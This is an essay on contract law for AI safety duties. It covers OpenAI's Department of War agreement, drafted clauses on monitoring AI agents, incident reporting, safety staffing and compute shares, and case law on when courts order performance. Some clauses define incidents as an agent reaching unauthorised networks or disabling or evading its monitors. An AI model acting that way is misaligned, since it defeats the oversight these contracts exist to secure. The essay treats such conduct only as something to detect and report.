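In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) with models for classified work, after Anthropic had failed to agree terms with the Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract and some wording added on 2 March. Most of these terms are promises by the Department, since they restrict what it may do with the models.

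| Subject | What the published wording provides | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | A broad permission |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Depends partly on the Department's own policy |
| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Depends partly on the Department's own policy |
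| Testing of weapons | Under a Department directive dated 25 January 2023, AI in autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment | Names a dated text, but may only describe it |
| Private information | Handling will comply with listed laws, with no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Leaves room for constrained monitoring |
| Domestic policing | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | Follows the law |
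| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | The firmest, but OpenAI would have to prove intent |

OpenAI says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The published wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. If the Department changed its policy to stop requiring human control of a particular weapon, and no law or regulation required that control, OpenAI could not claim a breach.

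OpenAI also relies on its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around a model, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, that the Department can reach the models only through the cloud, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will be "in the loop". None of this is in the contract language that OpenAI quotes, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the Department agreed to. If a classifier blocked a request that the Department considers lawful, the Department could rely on its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI would need a clause giving it the final say. "In the loop" is also vague, since it could mean that staff can stop an operation or only that they read a summary a month later.

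Because OpenAI runs the stack, it may be able to detect and block a forbidden use itself, without proving anything to a judge. The supplier in the model contract lacks this practical advantage. The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach of its own contract is termination.

The most disputed question is whether the contract binds the Department to the law as it stood at signing. OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department must keep to current standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote on X that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

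Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that OpenAI's published wording does not freeze the law. They cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), where savings banks had promised regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes". On their account, the Supreme Court held that the phrase required the banks to obey new laws as they arose. Lawyers who want to freeze the law use a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI's wording has none. Howard and Versweyveld read its sentence about the 2023 directive as a statement of fact that creates no duty.

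They also argue that the government cannot contract away its power to legislate. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple had accepted free lifetime rail passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour them. This argument is weaker because *Mottley* shows that a contract can't authorise what a later law forbids, whereas OpenAI fears that a later law or policy will allow what it wanted the contract to forbid. Customers often promise not to do things that are legal, and such a promise by the Department wouldn't limit the laws Congress could pass.

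Howard and Versweyveld are probably right about the result, though, because the contract gives a date for the directive but not for "applicable law" or "Department policy", which suggests that those two can change. OpenAI could reply that saying AI "must" undergo testing creates a duty to test, but even then the Department would owe OpenAI only testing, not human control. Mulligan's statement of what OpenAI intended may not help much either. Courts generally look for the meaning a reasonable outsider would take from the words, which is how Will describes Delaware's approach.

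To secure human control whatever the law says, OpenAI would have needed something like this:

> The Department will not use the AI System to attack a target unless a human operator has approved that attack, even if law or Department policy at the time would allow it.

The March wording also directly prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. But the preceding sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Department could argue that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could have avoided that argument by leaving out the phrase.

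### Drafting promises 1 to 3

For each safety duty, the parties need to settle what triggers it, whether it has a deadline, who receives the report, what standard applies, what records the developer keeps, and how either side can prove what happened. The versions below are illustrations with invented numbers.

A weak version of promise 1 would be: "The Developer will use reasonable efforts to monitor its AI agents." A stronger one would be:

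> Whenever an Agent is running on the Cluster, at least two trained monitors will be on duty and will open every high-severity alert within 15 minutes. Exhibit C defines high severity, and the Developer may not narrow the definition without the Supplier's written consent. The Developer will log every shift, alert and response, keep the logs for 24 months, and give them to the Auditor within five business days of a request. If the logs for a shift are missing, the Developer must prove that the monitors were on duty.

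Without the sentence about Exhibit C, the developer could meet the 15-minute limit by classifying almost nothing as severe. The clause's last sentence matters because a claimant in a Delaware contract case, for example, must prove that a breach more likely than not occurred. Without it, the supplier would have almost no evidence if the developer quietly dropped the night shift and kept no logs. A developer whose supplier is also a competitor, as Anthropic's is, can accept this more easily because the auditor is independent and owes both sides confidentiality.

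The logs show that somebody was on duty, but not that they would have noticed an incident. The auditor could therefore plant 20 harmless test incidents each quarter, and the contract could require the monitors to catch at least 16. If each test is independent, a team that normally catches 90% of incidents would pass about 96% of the time, and a team that catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. The test is worse at telling good teams from mediocre ones, since a team that catches 70% would still pass about 24% of the time. Requiring 18 catches would cut that to about 4%, but the 90% team would then fail about one quarter in three.

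A weak version of promise 2 would be: "The Developer will promptly notify the Supplier of any serious incident." The model contract's 72-hour limit is better, but it leaves open when the 72 hours begin. If they begin when the developer confirms an incident, it could investigate for three weeks and still report on time. A stronger version would be:

> An Incident occurs when an Agent connects to a network or computer that the Developer has not authorised it to use, or disables or evades monitoring. The Developer will telephone and email the Supplier's duty security officer within 72 hours after any employee or contractor first has reason to suspect an Incident, whether or not the Developer has confirmed it. The Developer will follow this with a written report on the Incident's cause and effects within 14 days. The Developer will log every suspected Incident, including those it later rules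 out.

Under this wording, an attack on a hospital's network launched from the supplier's chips would count, as would ten minutes of unauthorised internet access. The developer may also have to report under statute, with different deadlines, so the contract should provide that neither report replaces the other.

For promise 3, "The Developer will maintain appropriate safety staffing" would be weak. The model contract's figure of 20 "qualified safety engineers" is much stronger, though the developer could still meet it by giving 20 existing programmers new job titles. A tighter version would be:

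> The Developer will employ at least 20 full-time Safety Engineers, each of whom has the qualifications in Exhibit D and spends at least 80% of working time on the tasks listed there. If the number falls below 20, the Developer will restore it within 60 days. Each month a named officer will send the Supplier a signed statement of posts, vacancies and hours worked on each task.

The signed statement makes it riskier to hide a lapse. An officer who knows there are only 12 engineers must either admit a breach or sign a false statement, and a false statement that causes the supplier a loss might support a fraud claim. In the *Fortis* appeal, the court held that a clause limiting the parties to certain remedies could not by itself eliminate fraud claims. The fraud there happened before the parties signed the contract, so a false monthly statement would be a different case.

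### Measuring a share of the computing power

Twenty engineers may achieve little without chips for their experiments, so a supplier or customer might also ask the developer to devote 10% of its research compute to safety. That share is much harder to measure than a headcount, though it looks as precise.

Suppose the developer runs 100,000 chips for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. It classes 15% of that, or 10.8 million, as research, and uses the rest to train its next commercial model and serve customers. It uses 0.9 million chip-hours to test models for dangerous abilities and study how they work inside, and another 2.1 million to train the commercial model to refuse harmful requests and to run the software that monitors its agents.

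| What counts as safety work | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and studying models (0.9 million chip-hours) | 8.3% | 1.25% |
| The same, plus refusal training and monitoring (3.0 million) | 27.8% | 4.2% |

The developer could claim 27.8%, nearly three times the promised 10%, while the supplier could say that the developer had fallen short. The 27.8% figure is dubious because it counts refusal training and monitoring as safety work but leaves the compute they run on out of the total. However, a contract that says only "10% of research compute" doesn't clearly rule out that way of counting.

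The contract would therefore need to list the tasks that count as safety work and define the total compute. It would also need a measuring period, or the developer could put off all its safety work until the last few months. An hour on an old chip should count for less than an hour on a new chip that does several times as much work. A developer like Anthropic, which rents from at least four suppliers, would have to produce records from all of them, since no single supplier can see the total.

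A simpler promise would be to reserve a fixed number of chips, say 5,000 of the 100,000, for an account that only the head of safety controls. The supplier could check from its own billing data that the account exists and that somebody is using the chips. An auditor would still have to look at a sample of the jobs to find out whether they are safety work.

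## Will a court order a company to go on performing a safety duty?

Clear wording makes a court order possible, but a judge can still refuse. English and American judges ask whether money would be enough, whether they would have to keep supervising the work, whether an order would be too harsh on the promisor, and whether they can word it clearly enough to be obeyed. The American Restatement covers these points in sections 359 and 360 (damages), 366 (supervision), 364 (unfairness) and 362 (certainty). The leading cases concern supermarkets, fuel and business software, so what follows about AI is reasoning by analogy.

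### When money is enough

Section 360 gives three reasons why damages may be inadequate. The promisee may struggle to prove its loss, buy a suitable substitute, or collect what the court awards. Suppose the developer in the model contract drops its night shift. The supplier could hire a security firm and claim the cost, but only if the developer let the firm see what its agents were doing. Without that access, the supplier could not buy a substitute. It would also struggle to prove a loss, because its only harm so far would be a small added risk of disaster.

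The developer would reply that a supplier with no loss needs no remedy. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Beswick v Beswick* (1968). A coal merchant had transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week. The nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow sued on behalf of the estate, which had lost nothing, so damages would probably have been tiny. The court ordered the nephew to pay her.

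A supplier could argue in the same way that an order is the only useful remedy when a lapse endangers outsiders. But the nephew had promised to pay a particular person, while promise 1 mentions nobody outside the contract. *Remedy of Specific Performance* (1998), a comment on the Sheffield supermarket litigation, suggests that the wording can matter. In the earlier *Braddon Towers* case, a supermarket had promised not to injure the goodwill of the other businesses in its shopping centre. The comment argues that this promise made the claim for an order stronger than the one in Sheffield, although the judge in *Braddon Towers* reluctantly refused the order. A supplier should therefore have the contract state that the monitoring is there to protect the public as well as the supplier.

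American buyers of goods can also rely on section 2-716 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It lets a court order delivery if the goods are unique "or in other proper circumstances". Chips are goods, but a developer that rents time on chips in someone else's building takes nothing away, so a court would probably treat the contract as one for services, or possibly as an equipment lease, for which the Code has an almost identical rule. Monitoring and incident reporting are clearly services. The classification may not matter much, because judges deciding service cases ask similar questions under the Restatement.

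### Scarce fuel and scarce chips

A shortage can leave a buyer unable to replace even an ordinary commodity. Sky Petroleum had agreed to buy all the petrol and diesel for its filling stations from VIP Petroleum for ten years at a fixed price. According to LawTeacher's *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (2019), VIP tried to end the contract during a fuel shortage, claiming that Sky had broken the credit terms, and Sky could not find another supplier. In 1974 an English judge ordered VIP to keep supplying Sky until the trial. A buyer can normally get petrol elsewhere, but Sky might have gone out of business before it could collect damages.

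English courts rarely order a company to go on performing. *Snell's Equity*, a leading textbook quoted in CMS's *Oil & Gas*, confines such orders to very exceptional cases where the normal market is not working. In 2020 an English court refused to order delivery of vacuum gas oil, a refinery product, to the trading company VTB, which had already paid for it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reports that the court saw no general market failure and objected that an order would have given VTB something close to ownership of oil that nobody had set aside for it.

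American courts have been more willing to order performance. In 1970 Amoco agreed to supply the distributor Laclede with propane for housing developments in Missouri until natural gas mains reached them. After a winter shortage and a dispute over prices, Amoco told Laclede that the agreement was over. Writing for the federal appeal court in *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company*, Ross (1975) accepted that propane was readily available by then and that Laclede had two other suppliers under contract. He still directed the trial judge to order performance, because Laclede probably could not have found another company willing to make a long-term commitment. Under his test, damages rule out an order only if they are as "certain, prompt, complete, and efficient" as the order would be.

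According to the Eighth Circuit's *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company* (1976), the trial judge then issued the order, and Laclede's claim for damages remained open. A promisee can therefore seek both an order requiring future performance and damages for past breaches in the same case.

The market for computing power looks more like the propane market in *Laclede* than the petrol market in *Sky*. Developers can get chips, but they may have to pay more for them. Anthropic said it paid significantly more for short-term capacity than for comparable capacity under long contracts. This higher price weakens the case for an order because a judge can use it to calculate damages. If the supplier in the model contract abandoned it after eight months and the developer could rent equivalent chips for 130 million dollars a month instead of 100 million, its extra cost over the remaining 28 months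 would be 840 million dollars, which is a large sum but easy to calculate. The developer would have a better case for an order if no other supplier could offer a single cluster big enough for its planned training run.

Chip scarcity strengthens the claim of a developer that wants its supplier to go on supplying, or to secure the site under promise 6. It doesn't help a supplier that wants the developer to resume monitoring, because the supplier has plenty of chips. The supplier needs access to the developer's systems, which it cannot get elsewhere.

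### The supermarket in Sheffield

The main obstacle to an English order on promise 1 is *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll*, the Sheffield case. Argyll, which ran the Safeway supermarkets, decided to close 27 of them, including the Sheffield shop, which had lost about £70,000 in the previous year. The landlord asked Argyll to stay until it found a replacement and offered to negotiate a temporary rent cut. Argyll did not reply, because the manager who received the letter had lost his job in the reorganisation. It closed the shop and stripped out the fittings. Estates Gazette reports that Argyll admitted breaching the lease and agreed to pay damages, so the only dispute was whether a court should order it to trade there until the lease ended in August 2014.

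The trial judge, Judge Maddocks, refused to make the order. English courts had a settled practice of not ordering anyone to run a business, and he thought it sensible. Refitting the shop would have cost more than £1 million. The landlord's loss was hard to assess, but courts had made similar assessments before.

The Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one. The majority, Leggatt and Roch LJJ, thought the promise clear enough to enforce because Argyll had known how to run the shop before it closed. They also thought damages inadequate because the closure would reduce the number of customers visiting the centre and could lower the rents of other units, and because the other tenants had no claim against Argyll. Leggatt LJ accused Argyll of "gross commercial cynicism". According to *Remedy of Specific Performance*, Millett LJ dissented because he feared exposing Argyll to large and unlimited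 losses.

The order never took effect, because the court had suspended it for three months and Argyll found another company to take over the lease. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, it was mostly about who should pay the legal costs, but the five judges unanimously restored Judge Maddocks's decision. Lord Hoffmann gave several reasons and did not think any one of them would necessarily be enough alone.

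His main concern was supervision, by which he meant that the landlord could keep coming back to court for rulings on whether Argyll was obeying. The court could enforce its order only by punishing Argyll for contempt. Argyll would have to run an unwanted business under a "sword of Damocles", and each hearing would be expensive because the accusation was so serious. With promise 1, the supplier might return to court to argue that a monitor had fallen asleep or that an alert had waited 16 minutes instead of 15.

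Lord Hoffmann also thought the promise too vague. The words "keep the demised premises open for retail trade" did not specify how much trade Argyll had to do, or on how much of the floor. He did not accept that Argyll's earlier practice filled the gap. A tenant under an order might sensibly cut its costs as far as the words allowed, and the court would have to decide how far that was. A developer ordered to "monitor its agents" might likewise hire the cheapest staff it could find.

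Another objection was that an order could give the landlord more than it had lost. If obeying costs the promisor far more than the breach costs the promisee, the promisee can charge for waiving the order. Suppose a judge ordered the developer to restore the night shift for the remaining 28 months, at 1 million dollars a month. The supplier could offer to waive the order for 10 million dollars. The developer would save 18 million, and the supplier would collect 10 million for a loss of almost nothing. The people an unwatched agent might harm would be no safer than before the order. Safety duties are especially exposed to this problem because the party that holds the order does not bear most of the risk.

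Finally, Lord Hoffmann disliked forcing hostile companies to keep working together, since an order prolongs a dispute that damages would end. He doubted that an English court could later vary a final order simply because it had become oppressive or hard to enforce. This could be a problem in AI, where an order requiring two human monitors per shift might outlast the technology it was written for.

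Lord Hoffmann left some room for exceptions, including gross breaches of personal faith and attempts to use the threat of non-performance as blackmail. A supplier that discovered an intruder in its data centre and refused to act until the developer paid a higher rent might fall within the second exception, but one that dropped a night shift to save money probably would not. Lord Hoffmann saw Argyll and its landlord as large, sophisticated companies with purely financial interests, and an English judge would see most AI developers and compute suppliers the same way.

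### Activities and results

Lord Hoffmann's distinction between orders to carry on an activity and orders to achieve a result is the most useful part of his opinion for someone drafting a safety duty. It explains why English courts have ordered companies to build and repair things but not to run shops. Even an order to achieve a result must be precise enough for the defendant to instruct its contractors properly.

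Some activities can be turned into results. In *Posner v Scott-Lewis* (1987), a landlord had promised to employ a resident porter for a block of flats. An earlier court had refused to enforce a similar promise because it would have had to supervise the porter's work. According to LawTeacher, the judge in *Posner* saw that the landlord only had to sign an employment agreement providing for those services, and ordered it to perform. On the same reasoning, a judge who would not order the developer to monitor its agents round the clock might order it to sign a contract by 1 April with a monitoring firm from an agreed list. This would not guarantee good monitoring, but the firm would have its own contractual duties and a reputation to protect. (Whether a court can make a company keep particular employees is a separate problem.)

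The contract can also assign fact-finding to someone other than the judge. The parties could name an independent monitor to inspect the logs each month and certify whether at least two people were on duty. They could also agree that an expert's decision on disputed alerts will be final, which courts normally respect if the expert answers the right question and there is no fraud. The judge would then check only whether the certificate exists. In an earlier case that Lord Hoffmann quoted, Lord Wilberforce said that courts had "ample machinery, through certificates, or by enquiry" to check completed work. American federal judges can also appoint a master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to oversee compliance with an order, usually at the parties' expense.

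Appointing a monitor meets only some of Lord Hoffmann's objections. The supplier can still sell its consent, and the developer still faces contempt if it fails to perform. But the supplier will find it harder to take a trivial complaint back to court once an expert has rejected it.

Scottish experience suggests that Lord Hoffmann overestimated the danger, at least for shops. Safeway also closed a supermarket in an Edinburgh shopping centre in 1995, in breach of a similar promise. In *Highland & Universal Properties Ltd v Safeway Properties Ltd*, reported by Estates Gazette, the highest civil court sitting in Scotland upheld an order to keep the premises open until the lease ended in 2009, changing only the definition of opening hours. The Lord President, its senior judge, said that such orders had not produced the heavy litigation feared in England, and that tenants had not found them hard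 to obey. A Scottish court would punish a breach only if it was deliberate. The Lord President was giving his impression of a few recent retail cases rather than a count, and shop hours are easier to check than the quality of AI monitoring.

American law is more open to such orders than *Argyll* is. Under section 366 of the Restatement, a court considers whether the burden of supervision would be disproportionate to the benefit of an order and the harm of refusing one, so a serious public danger can justify more work for the judge. In *Laclede*, Ross said that courts frequently ignore the supervision objection when the public interest is involved, as it was with propane for people's homes. A supplier could make the same argument for monitoring that stops AI agents from breaking into hospitals. The comparison is imperfect because the residents in *Laclede* would have lost their heating fuel,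 whereas a month without monitoring usually harms nobody.

Public interest can also count against an order. Under section 364, courts should refuse an order that would cause unreasonable hardship or loss to the promisor or to third parties. Paying for a night shift that costs 1% of the monthly rent is hardly an unreasonable hardship. But if the supplier asked the judge to stop all the developer's agents until monitoring resumed, the developer could argue that this would harm customers who rely on them.

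### Oracle's promise to keep supporting HP

The closest case to an AI contract may be a dispute over database software. HP made servers that ran on a chip called Itanium, and more than 80% of them used Oracle's database. By 2010, the companies' relationship had soured because Oracle had bought one of HP's competitors and then hired HP's former chief executive, Mark Hurd. HP sued Hurd, and in the settlement Oracle promised to keep offering its "product suite" on HP's machines, in keeping with how the companies had worked together before it hired him. Six months later, Oracle announced that it would stop developing software for Itanium.

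HP sued in June 2011 for specific performance, damages and a declaration of what the settlement required. In August 2012, after a 12-day trial, the judge ruled that Oracle had to go on offering the products, including new versions, at no charge to HP for as long as HP sold the servers. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Hewlett-Packard Company v. Oracle Corporation* (2021), the ruling was on HP's claim for a declaration. A month later Oracle announced that it would resume the work, while reserving its right to appeal. Fortune (2016) reported Oracle's statement that it had supplied all its latest software for the servers since the ruling.

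By then many customers had moved to other servers. A jury awarded HP $3.014 billion in 2016, and the appeal court upheld the award in 2021. Oracle paid $4.66 billion, including interest, in October 2021, according to CRN's *HPE Must Pay Oracle $30M In Long-Running Legal Dispute, Jury Rules*.

Oracle therefore resumed performing a continuing technical duty without repeated compliance hearings, and without a judge having to manage its engineers. But Oracle had a strong financial reason to cooperate. The jury had not yet assessed damages, and Oracle told the court that HP would have to revise its claim substantially because the work was resuming. A declaration would put much less pressure on a developer that had dropped its night shift, since the supplier's damages might be close to zero.

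The case also offers a way around one of Lord Hoffmann's objections. Although Oracle's co-president had resisted adding specifics to the settlement, the judge could work out the duty because the clause expressly tied it to the earlier partnership. The Sheffield lease contained no such reference, so Lord Hoffmann refused to look at how Argyll had run the shop. A developer that already monitors its agents well could promise to continue "at least to the standard described in Exhibit C, as practised on 1 January 2026". Exhibit C would need to describe that practice precisely, because an order backed by contempt requires more precision than the declaration and damages HP obtained.

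### Agreeing in advance that damages are not enough

American contracts often say that a breach would cause "irreparable harm", meaning harm that money cannot repair, and that the other party may seek an injunction. Delaware judges generally treat such a clause as enough to establish irreparable harm. In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court relied on one when it upheld a four-month ban on a hostile takeover bid by a company that had misused confidential information. But judges can disregard the clause if the facts plainly contradict it, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained later that year in *AM General Holdings v. Renco Group*.

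English judges give these clauses less weight. In *Quadrant Visual Communications v Hutchison Telephone* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that a contract could not remove the court's discretion over specific performance. A clause might still help as evidence of what the parties expected. Lord Hoffmann assumed that Argyll and its landlord both knew the remedy would probably be damages, and a court would find it harder to assume this of companies that had agreed the opposite in writing.

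A bare statement that any breach would be irreparable is easy to dismiss, particularly if it covers every duty in the contract, including late invoices. The supplier would do better to give reasons:

> A failure to monitor Agents would expose people outside this agreement to serious harm, and the Supplier could not measure its own loss or arrange equivalent monitoring without the Developer's cooperation. The parties therefore agree that damages would not be an adequate remedy for a breach of promise 1.

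In Delaware, a clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm might settle whether damages are an adequate remedy. It would not settle, in any jurisdiction, whether the duty is clear enough to enforce or whether a court could supervise its performance. The clause also needs to be consistent with the rest of the contract. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI makes an indemnity CoreWeave's "sole remedy" for a breach of the acceptable use policy, and a general statement about irreparable harm would probably not override such specific wording.

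A cap on damages can also help a party that wants an order. In *AB v CD* (2014), an English Court of Appeal case, the owner of an online trading platform said it had ended a licence to market the platform. The licensee asked for an injunction to preserve its position until arbitrators could decide the dispute. The licence excluded lost profits and capped other damages, and the owner argued that the licensee could not complain about a limit it had accepted. The court held that the limit restricted what a party would pay for breaking the contract but did not permit a breach, so the licensee could rely on its unrecoverable losses in seeking the injunction.

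This could help the developer enforce promise 6. Suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability for a security failure at 50 million dollars, and the supplier switches off the alarms on the building that holds a model worth 500 million. If an intruder stole the model, damages would leave most of the loss uncovered. The developer could rely on this gap when asking for an urgent order to switch the alarms back on. *AB v CD* involved only a temporary injunction and does not bind courts in New York, whose law governs the CoreWeave agreement. But under English law, a supplier that negotiates a very low cap may be making an order against itself more likely.

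### France, Germany and India

In France, the developer's best defence on promise 1 would be that monitoring costs far too much compared with the supplier's interest in it, so the result could depend on what counts as that interest. A night shift costing 1 million dollars a month might look disproportionate if a judge counted only the supplier's own expected losses, but reasonable if the judge also counted the supplier's interest in not hosting an attack on outsiders.

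A French judge can back an order with an *astreinte*, a penalty that usually grows with each day of delay. The claimant receives the money on top of any damages. A penalty equivalent to 100,000 dollars a day would cost the developer 3 million dollars over a 30-day month, three times what it saved by dropping the night shift. The *astreinte* avoids the quasi-criminal procedure that troubled Lord Hoffmann, but it gives the supplier a similar opportunity to demand payment for releasing the developer from the order.

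In Germany, if the developer had to install a particular alarm system at an accessible site, a court could authorize the supplier to have a contractor do it at the developer's expense. Only the developer can write an honest report of what its own agents did, so a court could press it to comply under section 888 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Each fine is limited to 25,000 euros. The court can impose more than one, but even several would be small for a company that pays 100 million dollars a month for chips.

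India amended its Specific Relief Act in 2018 to make specific performance the normal remedy, removing the requirement that damages be inadequate. The Act still excludes contracts that involve "a continuous duty which the court cannot supervise". A defendant would say that Promise 1 falls within this exclusion. The supplier could answer that an independent monitor and a precise log make supervision possible, and the Act now allows a court to engage experts to assist it. The supplier would not need this argument to obtain a single overdue incident report, because delivering one report is not a continuous duty.

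The Act also excludes contracts that are "in their nature determinable", meaning, at least, those that a party can end without giving a reason. In *Indian Oil Corporation v Amritsar Gas Service* (1991), either side could end a gas distribution agreement on 30 days' notice, and the Supreme Court of India limited the distributor to compensation for the notice period. A compute agreement like Anthropic's with SpaceX would face the same objection once either side could end it on 90 days' notice. An English or American court might not refuse an order outright, but the order would achieve little if the defendant could give notice immediately and leave 90 days later.

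### Which promises would a court order the developer or supplier to keep?

The supplier has the best chance of an order if the developer breaks promise 5 by refusing to let the evaluator in. Nobody else can open the developer's systems, so money can't buy a substitute, and a judge can check in a few minutes whether the evaluator's accounts work. The developer's strongest objection would be that the evaluator might leak trade secrets, but a judge could require a confidentiality agreement, or the parties could attach one to the contract. The supplier would still need to have settled who the evaluator is and what it may see, since a judge is unlikely to define the scope of the test.

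An incident report under promise 2 is nearly as easy to order if the supplier already knows that something happened, because the judge can specify the incident, the questions to answer and the deadline. An order to report every future incident is much harder to get. It would largely repeat the contract while adding the threat of contempt, and the parties could return to court each time they disagreed about whether an event was serious.

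The same distinction applies to promise 6. A judge could order the supplier to repair a broken gate or hand over last month's intrusion log, but an order to "keep the site secure" would be vague in the way Lord Hoffmann criticised. The developer has a stronger argument that damages would be inadequate than the supplier has on promise 1, because a stolen model would be the developer's own loss, and the developer may have nowhere else to move a large cluster quickly.

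Courts are least likely to grant a direct order to monitor agents for the rest of the contract, particularly in England. The stronger version of promise 1, which requires two trained monitors on duty and a 15-minute limit for opening alerts, answers the objection that the duty is too vague. It does not answer the objections that an order could lead to repeated hearings and let the supplier sell its consent. In the United States, a supplier with evidence of a continuing danger to the public would have a reasonable argument under section 366. Outside the United States, it should ask for a narrower order.

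The table gives an order a judge could plausibly write for each promise, with invented dates and details. The assessments are estimates for a dispute in England or the United States.

| Promise | A workable order | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Access for the evaluator | "By noon on 3 March, give the six evaluators listed in Schedule 1 working accounts on the model, subject to the confidentiality terms in Schedule 2." | Good |
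| 2. Incident report | "By 10 March, deliver a signed report on the agent activity of 14 February, answering the questions in Schedule 3." | Good, if the supplier can show that an incident probably occurred |
| 6. Site security | "By 1 April, repair the access gates and alarms listed in Schedule 4 and produce the independent engineer's certificate." | Fair |
| 1. Monitoring | "By 1 April, sign a monitoring contract on the terms in Schedule 5 with one of the three firms listed there." | Poor to fair, and only if the contract already provides for outside monitoring |

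## Can a court make a company keep particular safety staff?

Promise 3 of the model contract requires the developer to employ at least 20 qualified safety engineers. English and American courts don't order individuals to work for somebody, however clear the contract is. That rule may or may not also protect a company that promised to employ people, depending largely on whether the contract names a person, a post or a number of staff. No court appears to have ruled on an AI company's safety staffing, so the cases below come from other fields and concern a dancer, porters and a football coach.

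### The rule against compelling personal service

Personal service is work that depends on the individual who does it. The English case lawyers usually cite on it is *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890). According to Legum's *Brief of De Francesco v Barnum*, a child agreed to serve a stage-dancing teacher for seven years. The teacher did not have to give her any work, paid her only when he did, and could end the arrangement at will, though she could not. She left to work for Barnum, and the teacher sued him for inducing her to break the contract, but lost because the contract was invalid. Lawyers remember the case for Lord Justice Fry's warning that courts should take care not to turn contracts of service into contracts of slavery.

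The American Restatement has the same rule in section 367, which Open Casebook reproduces: "A promise to render personal service will not be specifically enforced." In Britain, section 236 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* bars courts from compelling an employee to work or turn up for work, whether by ordering performance of an employment contract or by restraining a breach of it.

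California's rule protects employers as well as employees. Section 3390 of its Civil Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars orders to enforce an obligation "to render personal service" or "to employ another in personal service". The British section protects only employees, so it doesn't stop a judge from ordering a company to hire somebody. Under the Californian section, the supplier in the model contract might fail to get an order even if every safety engineer wanted to stay.

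### Do the reasons for the rule fit a company?

A textbook chapter on vLex Canada, *Specific Performance*, gives four traditional reasons for the rule. Three are personal liberty, broken trust and the difficulty of supervising the work. The fourth, which now matters less, was that a court should not compel one side to perform if it could not compel the other.

Many American lawyers assume that a court order to work would breach the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude. Krawiec and Oman (2025) disagree in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*. They trace the rule against such orders to early nineteenth-century English judges, who refused them for practical reasons such as the difficulty of monitoring the work. American courts began to mention servitude only after the Amendment, when the rule was already settled, and the Supreme Court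 has never had to decide the point. They would allow an order if the worker had agreed to it in writing and had roughly equal bargaining power, and if money would not be enough. In a response, Telman (2025) also calls the absolute rule a barrier to the development of the law.

Even their proposal would rarely apply to a safety engineer. Most American employees work at will, so they can quit at any time without breaking a contract and have made no promise to stay that a court could enforce. Promise 3 doesn't call for an order against an engineer anyway, because the developer owes the duty. Having to hire somebody costs a company money but doesn't take away its liberty.

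An employee's liberty becomes a concern again if the contract names her. If a court ordered a developer to keep a particular researcher for three years, the developer would have a strong reason to make leaving painful for her, for instance by threatening to take back her shares.

Courts also dislike forcing people to work together again after they have fallen out. In *DK Holdings v. Miva* (2016), quoted by the legal research company Alexi, a federal court in California referred to the "friction and social costs" of reuniting an employer and an employee. This reason does protect companies. According to Hall Approved, when a teacher sought his job back in the Ohio case *Felch v. Findlay College* (1963), the court observed that his services no longer had any value to the college.

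The argument about trust is weaker for safety staff than for most employees. A developer may lose trust in the head of its monitoring team because she keeps reporting problems, which is a sign that she was doing her job. Some legislatures allow reinstatement despite such friction. New Zealand's Employment Relations Act 2000, for example, lets a tribunal give a dismissed worker the job back. But that claim belongs to the worker, not to her employer's supplier. And even if a judge orders the employer to keep her, a manager can make her ineffective by ignoring her emails.

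The difficulty of judging quality is the best of the three reasons. Mr Justice Megarry gave the example of a singer, in a passage from *Giles v Morris* that appears in Estates Gazette's *Posner and others v Scott-Lewis and others*. A court could punish a singer who stayed silent, but if he sang flat or too slowly, nobody could say whether he was doing it on purpose. Megarry called the courts' attitude "a strong reluctance rather than a rule", because the quality of some work is less a matter of opinion. Safety research is often hard to judge in the same way as singing. If a researcher spends a month looking for ways an agent could evade its monitors and finds none, she may have been lazy, or there may have been nothing to find.

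### The football coach

A South African court rejected all three reasons in *Santos v Igesund* (2002). Gordon Igesund signed a contract in July 2001 to coach Santos, a Cape Town football club, which then won the league. In June 2002, with a year left on his contract, he resigned to join a rival club, Ajax (Kleintjies, *Ajax swoop for Igesund*, 2002). He wanted job security and better pay, according to *Santos in court to force Igesund to coach* (Cape Argus, 2002). His contract said that if one party broke it, the other could cancel and claim damages or insist on performance. Santos insisted on performance. Mr Justice Desai ruled that the court could not force Igesund to coach, but on appeal in September three judges held that he had to carry on as head coach.

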